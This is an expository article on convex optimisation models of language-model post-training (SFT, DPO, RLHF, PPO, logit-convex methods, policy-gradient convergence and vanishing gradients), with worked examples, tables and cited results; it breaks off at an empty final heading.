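# Convex optimisation models of language-model post-training and how far they apply to deep networks

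## Post-training objectives and what convexity guarantees

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the preceding text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, which uses smaller, chosen datasets to teach the model to follow instructions and avoid responses people dislike. Its main forms are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, preference learning from comparisons between responses, and reinforcement learning against a reward.

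Theorists want to know whether post-training converges, whether two methods produce the same model, and whether a later stage undoes an earlier one. To prove such results, they often analyse a convex surrogate instead of the network. This is a simpler problem with a bowl-shaped loss surface, and convex problems have a long-established theory with strong results. But the loss of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is not convex in its weights, so a theorem about the surrogate needs a further argument before it applies to a real model.

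### Four objectives

Here $x$ denotes a prompt, $y$ a complete response, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model produces $y$ given $x$. Post-training researchers call this distribution over responses a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning.

SFT starts from $N$ prompts, each with a target response. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, write its loss as

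$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The negative log-likelihood loss falls as the model puts more probability on the target responses. A target with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

Preference data consist of pairs: for a prompt $x$, a labeller preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into numbers by supposing that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that

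$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred 50% of the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred 95% of the time. To estimate the rewards, developers train a second network, the reward model, to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which falls as the model scores the preferred response $y_w$ further above the rejected response $y_l$.

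Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy against that reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The objective rewards high-scoring responses and subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy $\pi_\theta$ from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the SFT model. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The penalty is included because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on. Unlike the other losses here, this one averages over responses that the policy itself generates,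 so the data change as the weights do.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, from which one can read the reward back as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a reward difference. Write $s_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for how far the policy's log-probability of a response stands above the reference policy's. Putting $\beta s_\theta$ into the Bradley–Terry model as the reward gives

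$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The DPO loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, by more than that of the rejected one. The gradient gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks more wrongly. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF and post-training, Lambert describes DPO as combining reward modelling and reinforcement learning into a single supervised-style loss. He also describes it as one interchangeable optimiser in a process that now runs over many rounds of feedback.

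### Convex, strictly convex, strongly convex, smooth

A function $f$ is convex if its value at the midpoint of any two points is at most the average of its values there. The textbook definition, which Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, uses, asks for the same at every point between the two:

$$f(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v) \le \lambda f(u) + (1-\lambda) f(v), \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

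A function of one variable is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. The functions $u^2$ and $|u|$ are convex, and so is any straight line. A convex function can also have a flat stretch at its minimum.

A convex function is *strictly* convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph touches the graph only at its ends, which rules out straight stretches, including flat ones. The logistic loss used in DPO and reward modelling, $\log(1+e^{-u})$, is strictly convex. It keeps decreasing as $u$ increases, but more and more gently.

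A *strongly* convex function bends upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. This means that, for some $\mu>0$, the graph lies on or above a parabola of curvature $\mu$ that touches it at each point. The function $u^2$ is strongly convex with $\mu = 2$, but the logistic loss is not strongly convex because its graph straightens out at both ends.

In this literature, a function is *smooth* if its slope changes no faster than some fixed rate $L$. A parabola of curvature $L$ that is tangent to the graph at any point then stays on or above the graph. The function $|u|$ is not smooth because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Smoothness is separate from convexity; for example, $\sin u$ is smooth but not convex.

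With many weights, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) replaces the second derivative. A twice-differentiable function is convex if every eigenvalue of its Hessian is nonnegative at every point, strongly convex if every eigenvalue is at least $\mu$, and smooth if every eigenvalue is at most $L$ in absolute value.

### What convexity buys

Every local minimum of a convex function is global. Suppose $u$ is a local minimum and some $v$ has a lower value. The line segment joining the graph at $u$ to the graph at $v$ slopes down towards $v$. Convexity means the graph lies on or below this segment, so points arbitrarily close to $u$ have lower values than $u$, which contradicts $u$ being a local minimum.

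The gradient is also informative about the whole surface, which for a general function it is not. A convex function lies above each of its tangents, and Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, build most of their proofs on this fact. Applied at a minimiser $\theta^*$ it gives

$$-\nabla f(\theta)\cdot(\theta^*-\theta) \;\ge\; f(\theta)-f(\theta^*) \;\ge\; 0.$$

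The left side compares the downhill direction with the direction to $\theta^*$. It is never negative, so a step downhill never points away from a minimiser.

From these facts come the known speeds. Gradient descent repeats $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\nabla f(\theta_t)$ with a step size $\gamma$. For a convex, smooth loss and $\gamma\le 1/L$, Garrigos and Gower prove that after $T$ steps

$$f(\theta_T) - f(\theta^*) \le \frac{\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2}{2\gamma T}.$$

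The number of weights does not appear, although it can hide in the distance $\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|$ and in $L$.

Real training computes each gradient on a small random batch of data, and the noise costs speed. With a constant step size the weights end up jittering around the minimum. Shrinking the step calms the jitter but slows the approach, and the best compromise gives an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. Even that holds for the average of the weights visited along the way, not for the last ones. (If one setting of the weights minimises the loss on every single example, the noise dies out there and the $1/T$ rate returns.)

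| Loss and gradients | Error after $T$ steps | Steps needed to cut the bound tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Convex and smooth, exact gradients | order $1/T$ | 10 times as many |
| Convex and smooth, noisy gradients | order $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 100 times as many |
| Strongly convex and smooth, exact gradients | order $(1-\mu/L)^T$ | about $2.3\,L/\mu$ more |
| Strongly convex and smooth, noisy gradients | order $1/T$ | 10 times as many |

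The error in the strongly convex rows is the squared distance to the minimiser, so the weights converge as well as the loss. The result in the last row requires step sizes that shrink over time, a case Weissmann analyses.

Without convexity, the general theorem for a smooth loss that is bounded below guarantees only that gradient descent passes through points where the gradient is small, and such a point may be a saddle. However, convexity is not necessary for fast convergence. Garrigos and Gower give the example of the non-convex function $u^2+3\sin^2 u$. Gradient descent reaches its minimum exponentially fast because the gradient is large wherever the loss is far from its lowest value. A fast-falling training loss is therefore poor evidence that the problem is convex.

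### What convexity does not buy

Convexity does not guarantee a unique minimiser, because a convex function can reach its minimum at infinitely many points. In post-training, for example, adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and so the Bradley–Terry loss, unchanged. A strictly convex function has at most one minimiser, but it may have none.

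The logistic curve has no minimum, because it keeps falling towards zero without reaching it at any finite $u$. Logistic regression behaves the same way on separable data, meaning data that some linear rule classifies without error. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains that scaling up any weights that separate the data drives the loss towards zero, and that in general infinitely many directions do so. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that under gradient descent on this loss, only the direction of the weights converges, and it converges to that of the rule with the widest margin around the data. A different optimiser, such as Adam, can converge to a different direction.

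This affects SFT, reward modelling and DPO, which all use losses of the logistic family. If a dataset has one target response per prompt and the model is flexible enough to fit it, the SFT loss approaches zero only as the model's scores grow without bound. The $1/T$ bound above then does not apply, because it depends on the distance to a minimiser that does not exist. The standard fix is to add a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, which changes the problem but makes any convex loss strongly convex, with exactly one finite minimiser.

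Convexity also does not determine how a model behaves on inputs outside the training data. Weissmann separates three questions: whether the model class contains a good answer, whether training finds the best fit to the data, and whether that fit carries over to new cases. Convergence theory addresses the second. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that when a linear classifier has more weights than examples and the data are separable, infinitely many weight directions label the training set correctly, but only some of them generalise well. Omitting the third question matters a great deal for language models, whose users type prompts that no dataset contains.

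### A network with two weights

The smallest deep network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, $f(x) = abx$. Ask it to output 1 when the input is 1, with squared error as the loss:

$$\ell(a,b) = (ab-1)^2.$$

The settings $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both have loss 0, but their midpoint $(0,0)$ has loss 1. A convex loss would be at most 0 at the midpoint, so this loss is not convex.

The two-weight network's loss is not convex, and most of the guarantees fail for it. At $(0,0)$ the gradient vanishes, so gradient descent started there never moves, although the point is a saddle (its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2). At $(-0.5,-0.5)$ the downhill direction leads towards $(-1,-1)$ and directly away from $(1,1)$. The perfect settings form the two branches of the hyperbola $ab=1$, with no path of zero loss between them. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*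 (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a linear network with $l$ square layers and full-rank data, the perfect solutions fall into $2^{l-1}$ disconnected pieces, whatever the width. It also constructs cases where the loss on the straight line between two perfect solutions grows without limit. The loss can rise between perfect solutions even within one branch of the hyperbola. In the two-weight network, $(10, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ are both perfect, but their midpoint $(5.05, 5.05)$ has a loss of about 600.

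The same obstacle arises in transformers. Each feed-forward layer computes a set of hidden units from its input and adds up their weighted outputs, so the order of the units doesn't matter. As Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, permuting the hidden units, with each unit's incoming and outgoing weights moved together, leaves the layer's function unchanged. Averaging the weights over all possible orderings gives every unit the same incoming and outgoing weights, so the averaged layer amounts to a single unit repeated. If the loss were convex, the averaged layer's loss would be no higher than the original's, so the loss is nonconvex if any trained layer has a lower loss than its averaged version.

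Theus and colleagues also measured how far real networks depart from convexity. They trained two small six-layer models in the style of GPT-2 independently, moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, and recorded how far the loss rose above the line joining the two end values. This barrier is never positive for a convex loss, but here it was 4.35. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the models' 50,257 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. A learned matching that only reordered components cut the barrier to 1.58, and one that could also rotate the vectors passed between layers cut it to 0.41.

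Some researchers make the stronger claim that reordering is the only source of nonconvexity, so that suitably aligned networks would all lie in one convex basin. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) reply in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that the existing evidence supports a weaker claim, about aligning networks pair by pair. Post-training has a more favourable starting point than these experiments because every run begins at a pretrained checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained from shared pretrained weights had no barrier between them, but add that this does not always hold outside computer vision.

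The two-weight network's loss is a parabola in the product $c = ab$, so it is convex in the output even though it is not convex in the weights. One can therefore look for convexity by treating the network's outputs as the variables. In a language model, these can be the logits, which are the scores that the model turns into token probabilities, or the policy itself, optimised over all possible distributions as if the network could represent any of them. Alternatively, one can keep the weights as variables and simplify the network. Freezing $a$ at a nonzero value leaves a parabola in $b$, and the counterpart in a language model is a linear layer trained on fixed features. One can also linearise the network, replacing the model with its first-order approximation around a checkpoint. Near $(1,1)$, for example, the product $ab$ becomes $a+b-1$.

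## Convexity in the logits, and how reinforcement learning loses it

At each position in a response, a language model computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the vector of logits $\mathbf z$ into probabilities, $\pi_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If training could set the logits freely, with no network in between, SFT would be a convex problem, but reinforcement learning would not, even with only two possible responses.

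### Why cross-entropy is convex

Suppose the target token at some position is $k$. The SFT loss there, also known as the cross-entropy, is

$$\ell(\mathbf z) = -\log \pi_k = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_k .$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_j$ is $\pi_j$, minus 1 if $j$ is the target. Differentiating again gives the Hessian $H_{\mathbf z} = \mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$, which is the covariance matrix of a token drawn from the model (written as a vector with a single 1). Along any direction $v$ in logit space, the curvature is

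$$v^\top H_{\mathbf z}\, v = \sum_j \pi_j v_j^2 - \Big(\sum_j \pi_j v_j\Big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{j\sim\pi}(v_j) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in the logits. The loss for a whole response is the sum of the losses at each position, so it is convex in all of the response's logits together. It is not strictly convex, because adding the same number to every logit at a position leaves the loss unchanged. It is also not strongly convex, because the variance shrinks towards zero as the model's probability concentrates on one token.

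DPO has this property only if each whole response is treated as a single item with its own logit. The loss then applies the convex function $\log(1+e^{-u})$ to a linear expression in two logits, so it is convex in them. The loss is not convex in token logits. If a token occurs only in the rejected response, raising its logit from very low to very high increases the loss from near zero towards a finite limit, which is impossible for a convex function on a line.

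### From logits to weights

Developers train weights, and the logits depend on the weights $\theta$ through the network. Applying the chain rule twice gives the Hessian in weight space:

$$\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell = \underbrace{J^\top H_{\mathbf z}\, J}_{\text{Gauss–Newton term}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}\,\nabla^2_\theta z_k}_{\text{network's own curvature}} .$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. Along a direction $u$ in weight space, the Gauss–Newton term equals the variance of $Ju$ under the model's distribution, so it is never negative. The second term, which *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (2024) calls the functional Hessian, can have either sign. For cross-entropy, it weights the curvature of each logit by the model's prediction error on that token.

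The loss is convex over a convex region of weight space exactly when the sum of the two terms has no negative eigenvalue anywhere in the region. If the logits are linear in the weights, the second term is zero and the loss is convex in the weights as well as in the logits. The second term is also zero where the errors are zero. *Error whitening* (2026) notes that the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the full Hessian at a minimum, which holds if the model fits every example perfectly. Natural text usually allows several continuations, so even an ideal model has errors on individual examples, and these cancel only on average over the possible continuations.

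The two-weight network $f(x)=abx$ shows both terms at work. Let its output at $x=1$, $z=ab$, be the target token's logit minus that of the only alternative, so that the SFT loss is $\log(1+e^{-ab})$. The determinant of the Hessian works out as

$$(1-\sigma(z))^2\,\big(2z\,\sigma(z)-1\big),$$

which is positive when $z$ exceeds about 0.74. At that point the network gives the target a probability of about 68%. Above it the Gauss–Newton term wins and the loss is locally convex. Below it the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. So a network can be nonconvex overall and still behave convexly once it predicts its targets reasonably well, which is roughly the situation in which SFT starts on a pretrained model.

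In a transformer, the second term has many sources. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues, 2025) derives both terms exactly for a complete transformer block and checks the component formulas against automatic differentiation. A single attention layer's output is linear in its value weights, so they add no curvature of their own there. But its query and key weights multiply each other inside a softmax, and layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on the weights. According to the paper, the resulting term often breaks convexity. The paper gives upper bounds on the term's size but doesn't establish how large it is in a trained model. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) cites measurements in which the Gauss–Newton part closely tracked the whole Hessian during training.

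### One good response and one bad one

Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and let $z$ be the good response's logit minus the bad one's. The policy chooses the good response with probability $p=\sigma(z)$, so the expected reward is also $\sigma(z)$. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, so the convex theory applies only where this function is concave. Its second derivative is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, so it is convex for $z<0$ and concave for $z>0$. Training therefore starts in the convex region if the initial policy usually chooses the bad response.

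SFT on the good response minimises $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is convex everywhere. This loss is exactly $-\log\sigma(z)$, so the two methods have the same goal and differ only by a logarithm. Their gradients, though, are very different:

- SFT pushes $z$ up with force $1-p$.
- Reinforcement learning pushes it up with force $p(1-p)$.

At $p=0.01$ the SFT gradient is 100 times larger than the RL gradient. The table gives the training time needed to raise $p$ to 50% with exact gradients and very small steps. Training time here is the number of steps times the step size.

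| Starting probability | SFT on the good response | Maximising expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 13 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.01% | 10.2 | 10,017 |

SFT needs time proportional to $\log(1/p)$, and reinforcement learning needs time proportional to $1/p$. Both eventually learn the good response, because neither gradient is zero at any finite $z$. SFT's advantage depends on being given the good response, which reinforcement learning has to find.

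### PPO and a convex replacement

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) argues that this difference in shape helps explain why reinforcement learning of language models is less stable than SFT. The paper compares SFT with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. It calls a loss "logits convex" if its Hessian with respect to the logits has no negative eigenvalues.

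PPO samples responses from a frozen copy of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. It assigns each sampled token $k$ an advantage $A$, an estimate of how much better than expected things went after that token. With $\rho = \pi_k/\pi_{\text{old},k}$ for the ratio of new to old probability, the loss is

$$-\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

Clipping sets the gradient to zero once the ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction. Before that happens, the loss is just a negative constant times $A\pi_k$, and its curvature along a direction $v$ is

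$$\frac{A\,\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{old},k}}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_\pi(v) - \big(v_k-\mathbb E_\pi v\big)^2\Big].$$

For a positive advantage, this is negative whenever $v_k$ lies more than one standard deviation from the mean, so the loss is not convex. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared deviation of $v_k$ is at most $(1-\pi_k)/\pi_k$ times the variance. PPO's loss is therefore locally convex where the sampled token has a probability of at least one half, and nonconvex where it has less, just as in the two-response case. For a negative advantage and three or more tokens, the loss is nonconvex at every setting of the logits where clipping is inactive, because the same quantity is negative when $v_k$ equals the mean and the other entries vary.

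Negative advantages also produce the gradient growth measured in the paper. The gradient on the sampled token's logit is proportional to $\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$. As PPO pushes a disfavoured token down from 90% to 72%, where a 20% clipping range would stop it, this factor rises from 0.09 to 0.20, so the gradient grows while the loss falls. On a fixed, smooth convex loss, gradient descent with a small enough step never increases the size of the gradient, so convexity does make an observable difference here.

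The paper's main proposition carries the argument to the weights. If $\theta^*$ is a nearby, nearly optimal setting, then for a loss that is convex in the logits

$$\nabla_\theta \ell\cdot(\theta-\theta^*) \;\approx\; \nabla_{\mathbf z}\ell\cdot(\mathbf z_\theta-\mathbf z_{\theta^*}) \;\ge\; 0 ,$$

so a downhill step doesn't point away from $\theta^*$. This is the tangent inequality for convex functions, applied to the logits. The approximation assumes that the network is linear in its weights between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, which amounts to deleting the second term of the Hessian. In support, the paper reports that 4,000 steps of PPO moved the weights of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by only 0.04% of their norm, and concedes that small movement does not by itself establish linearity.

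The proposed remedy, Logits Convex Optimization (LCO), turns each policy update into a fitting problem. The KL-penalised objective has a known best policy, which one obtains by adding $A/\beta$ to each of the old policy's logits. LCO trains the model towards this target with one of three losses:

- **LCO-MSE** is the mean squared difference between the model's logits and the target logits. It is strongly convex in the logits.
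- **LCO-LCH** replaces the square with $\log\cosh$, which grows only linearly for large differences. It is strongly convex on any bounded set of logits.
- **LCO-KLD** is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the model's, that is, cross-entropy with soft targets. It is convex and has the same Hessian as SFT.

The policies in the experiments had 3 to 4 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Each policy's reward came from a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters in the same family, trained with DPO. The baselines included PPO, GRPO (a relative of PPO that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt) and DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

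| Policy and benchmark | PPO | Best reinforcement learning baseline | LCO-KLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, MATH500 (% correct) | 55.4 | 57.8 (GRPO) | 60.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B, MATH500 (% correct) | 67.8 | 67.8 (PPO, DAPO) | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, QA-Feedback (mean reward) | 0.503 | 0.525 (DAPO) | 0.607 |
| Qwen-3-4B, AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-adjusted win rate, %) | 27.2 | 27.2 (PPO) | 32.9 |
| Mistral-3-3B, AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-adjusted win rate, %) | 26.4 | 27.8 (GRPO) | 27.1 |

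In a long training run on mathematics problems, PPO's gradients began to oscillate after about 6,000 steps, its output distribution spread out, and its accuracy fell. LCO-KLD's gradients stayed steady and its accuracy kept rising.

### Did convexity produce the gains?

LCO differs from PPO in several ways, most obviously in how much information it uses per step. In the main experiments, the DPO-trained model provides LCO with an advantage for every token in the vocabulary, whereas PPO conventionally has one only for the sampled token. LCO-KLD is therefore close to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's full distribution.

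One of the paper's two relevant comparisons is between LCO-KLD and two distillation methods, GKD and MiniLLM, using the same teachers. On MATH500 with Qwen-2.5-3B, GKD scored 56.4%, MiniLLM 55.2% and LCO-KLD 60.8%. The gaps were similar with Qwen-3-4B. Access to the teacher therefore doesn't fully explain LCO-KLD's results.

The other removes the dense signal, giving LCO an advantage for the sampled token and zero for all others. On MATH500, LCO-KLD still beat PPO by 48.8% to 41.3% with Qwen-2.5-1.5B and by 63.3% to 55.2% with Qwen-3-1.7B. When the reward came from an automatic answer checker instead, LCO-KLD beat GRPO by 61.4% to 56.2% with the Qwen-3 model. With the Qwen-2.5 model, the margin was 1.5 points, less than the spread between seeds.

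These results make it unlikely that the dense signal is the only cause, but they don't isolate the effect of convexity. Even with a sparse signal, LCO's target specifies a value for every logit. The sampled token's logit moves by $A/\beta$ and the others stay the same, so each update has a finite target for the whole distribution. PPO's loss sets no such target. The learning rates may also have differed, since the baselines kept their default settings.

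The ranking of the three losses also fits the theory poorly. LCO-MSE has the strongest convexity guarantee but came last of the three in five of the six mathematics comparisons. LCO-KLD, the only one that is not even locally strongly convex, came first in four. The paper credits convexity for the sample efficiency of LCO-LCH, but LCO-LCH has lower curvature than LCO-MSE everywhere. Robustness to noisy advantages, which the paper also mentions, fits this pattern better. The paper's bound on LCO's gradients, which tightens as the loss falls, requires smoothness but not convexity.

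A cleaner experiment would reverse the KL divergence and keep the target, teacher and sampling fixed. Minimising the divergence of the model from the target is equivalent to maximising the KL-penalised reward. This objective has the same optimum as LCO-KLD but is not convex in the logits. MiniLLM comes close because it uses the reversed divergence, but its target is the teacher's distribution rather than LCO's target. On current evidence, LCO works well at this scale, and convexity is one plausible reason. The paper lists other causes of instability that LCO does not remove, including noisy advantages and stale samples.

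The theory also doesn't show where a sequence of moving targets leads. Convexity applies to fitting one target, but LCO rebuilds its target as the policy changes, and its final models beat the fixed target computed from the initial policy (60.8% to 51.3% on MATH500 with Qwen-2.5-3B).

### What replaces convexity

The expected reward in the two-response case is nonconvex, but gradient ascent never gets stuck on it. The gradient $p(1-p)$ is the probability of the good response times the remaining gap to the best possible reward. With finite logits both factors are positive, so the gradient approaches zero only as the gap closes or as the probability of the good response approaches zero.

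Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a version of this for any number of responses. They studied a bandit, a one-step problem in which the policy picks one action from a list and receives its reward. Here an action corresponds to a complete response with its own free logit. They showed that the expected reward $R(\theta)$ can be non-concave in the logits, and that, if a single action $a^*$ is best,

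$$\|\nabla R(\theta)\| \;\ge\; \pi_\theta(a^*)\,\big[R^*-R(\theta)\big],$$

where $R^*$ is the best achievable reward. Inequalities of this kind, which bound the gradient from below by the remaining gap, carry the name of the mathematician Łojasiewicz. This one is "non-uniform" because the multiplier $\pi_\theta(a^*)$ changes with the policy. The function $u^2+3\sin^2 u$ from the previous section satisfies a uniform version.

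Mei and colleagues used the inequality to prove that, with exact gradients, the gap after $t$ steps is at most $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. They also proved that plain policy gradient cannot converge faster than order $1/t$. The bound has the same dependence on $t$ as the rate for smooth convex problems, but the constant $1/c^2$ can be very large. If $c$ is one in a million, it is $10^{12}$. Even for a policy that starts out uniform over $K$ actions, the bound is $5K^2/t$, and for a language model $K$ is the astronomical number of possible responses.

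No better proof can remove the multiplier, because the gradient can be close to zero even when the policy is far from optimal. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities $2\varepsilon$, $\tfrac12-2\varepsilon$ and $\tfrac12$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the policy's expected reward is almost 1 below the best possible, but the norm of the gradient is at most $3\varepsilon$.

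Training can also make $c$ much smaller than the starting probability. In one of their simulations, three actions had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. Starting from 1%, 5% and 94%, it took more than 7,000 steps. The expected reward at that second start is about 0.15, so both good actions are much better than average, and the runner-up's probability grows faster because it is more common. Once the runner-up dominates, the best action is only 0.1 better than average and has become rare.

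Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards spread-out policies, makes convergence exponentially fast in the same setting, but to a softened version of the optimum. The objective stays non-concave. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) extends the inequality to regularised policies that use functions other than softmax.

All these results assume free logits. In a network the weight gradient is $J^\top$ times the logit gradient, so it can vanish even where the logit gradient doesn't. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) replaces free logits with linear functions of fixed features, and its convergence rate also requires that some direction in feature space rank the actions in the same order as their rewards.

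### Vanishing gradients in language models

Upper bounds on the gradient survive the passage to real networks much better than lower bounds. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for a prompt $x$, with rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\|\nabla_\theta R(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\,\big(\text{standard deviation of the reward on } x\big)^{2/3}.$$

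Here $L$ is the response length and $\gamma$ is the largest norm of the Jacobian of the next-token logits. The proof assumes neither convexity nor linearity. If nearly all of a model's responses to a prompt get the same reward, the prompt contributes almost nothing to training, however low that reward is. PPO has the same problem at the start of each iteration.

Razin and colleagues then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts on which the pretrained model's rewards were low and hardly varied. On NarrativeQA, one of the three, reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10 on its own and 0.54 after an SFT phase. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses did not help.

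Poor exploration could also have explained this, because a model that never samples a good response cannot learn from it. To rule this out, they built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly, and pretrained the models so that the correct label started with very low probability on some inputs. Reinforcement learning still failed to learn those inputs in reasonable time, while SFT learned them quickly. For linear models on orthonormal inputs, they proved that reinforcement learning takes time at least of order $1/s^2$ and SFT at most of order $\log(1/s)$, where $s$ is the initial standard deviation of the reward. With two responses, $s^2=p(1-p)$, so the bounds follow the pattern in the table above.

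SFT on 1% of the labelled inputs, for 40% of the usual steps, was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT. Newer methods also deal with uninformative prompts. DAPO, for instance, discards prompts on which the sampled responses are all correct or all wrong. This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from prompts it never gets right.

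### Verifiable rewards and the gradient gap

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response and returns 1 or 0. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, showed that the two-response formula then has an exact counterpart for any network. Let $P$ be the model's success rate on a prompt. Let $g^+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over its correct responses, and $g^-$ the average over its incorrect ones. Then

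$$\nabla_\theta P = P(1-P)\,(g^+-g^-).$$

They call $g^+-g^-$ the gradient gap. Because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over all responses, the right-hand side also equals $P\,g^+$. SFT on the model's own correct responses would move the weights in the direction $g^+$, so policy gradient moves them in the same direction, with the step multiplied by $P$.

The analysis tracks the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. A step of length $\eta$ changes them by $\eta$ times the component of the gradient gap along the step, up to an error of order $\eta^2$. The success rate converges to 1 if the steps are short enough relative to that component and the products of step length and component sum to infinity. The success rate stalls below 1 if both that sum and the sum of squared step lengths stay bounded. The proofs assume that $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is bounded and changes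 smoothly with the weights, which is much weaker than convexity.

When the component never drops below a fixed positive value, a constant step length shrinks the failure rate exponentially. This rate isn't directly comparable with the slower $1/t$ rate of Mei and colleagues, because a step of constant length cancels the factor $P(1-P)$ that makes policy gradient slow. GRPO cancels part of this factor by dividing by the standard deviation of the reward, $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. In the two-response case, this cuts the time to reach 50% success from 108 to 20 for a 1% start, and from 10,017 to 200 for a 0.01% start.

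Suk and Duan constructed a problem in which steps that are too long make the success rate fall at every update and tend to zero, even though every update has a positive component along the gradient gap. The cause is second-order. If $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ varies more among wrong responses than among right ones along the update direction, a long step can raise the total probability of the wrong ones. They consider this plausible for language models, since there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

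In Suk and Duan's token-level version of the theorem, the safe step length is inversely proportional to response length and shrinks in proportion to $1-P$ as the success rate $P$ approaches 1. GRPO matches the length condition because it divides by length, but its steps shrink only like $\sqrt{1-P}$ as $P$ approaches 1, so they eventually become too long. Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why success rates in practice level off below 100%. This remains a hypothesis, because their theorems cover one prompt at a time and their experiments were simulations of a 100-action bandit with a simpler algorithm than GRPO.

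### Reward-weighted fine-tuning

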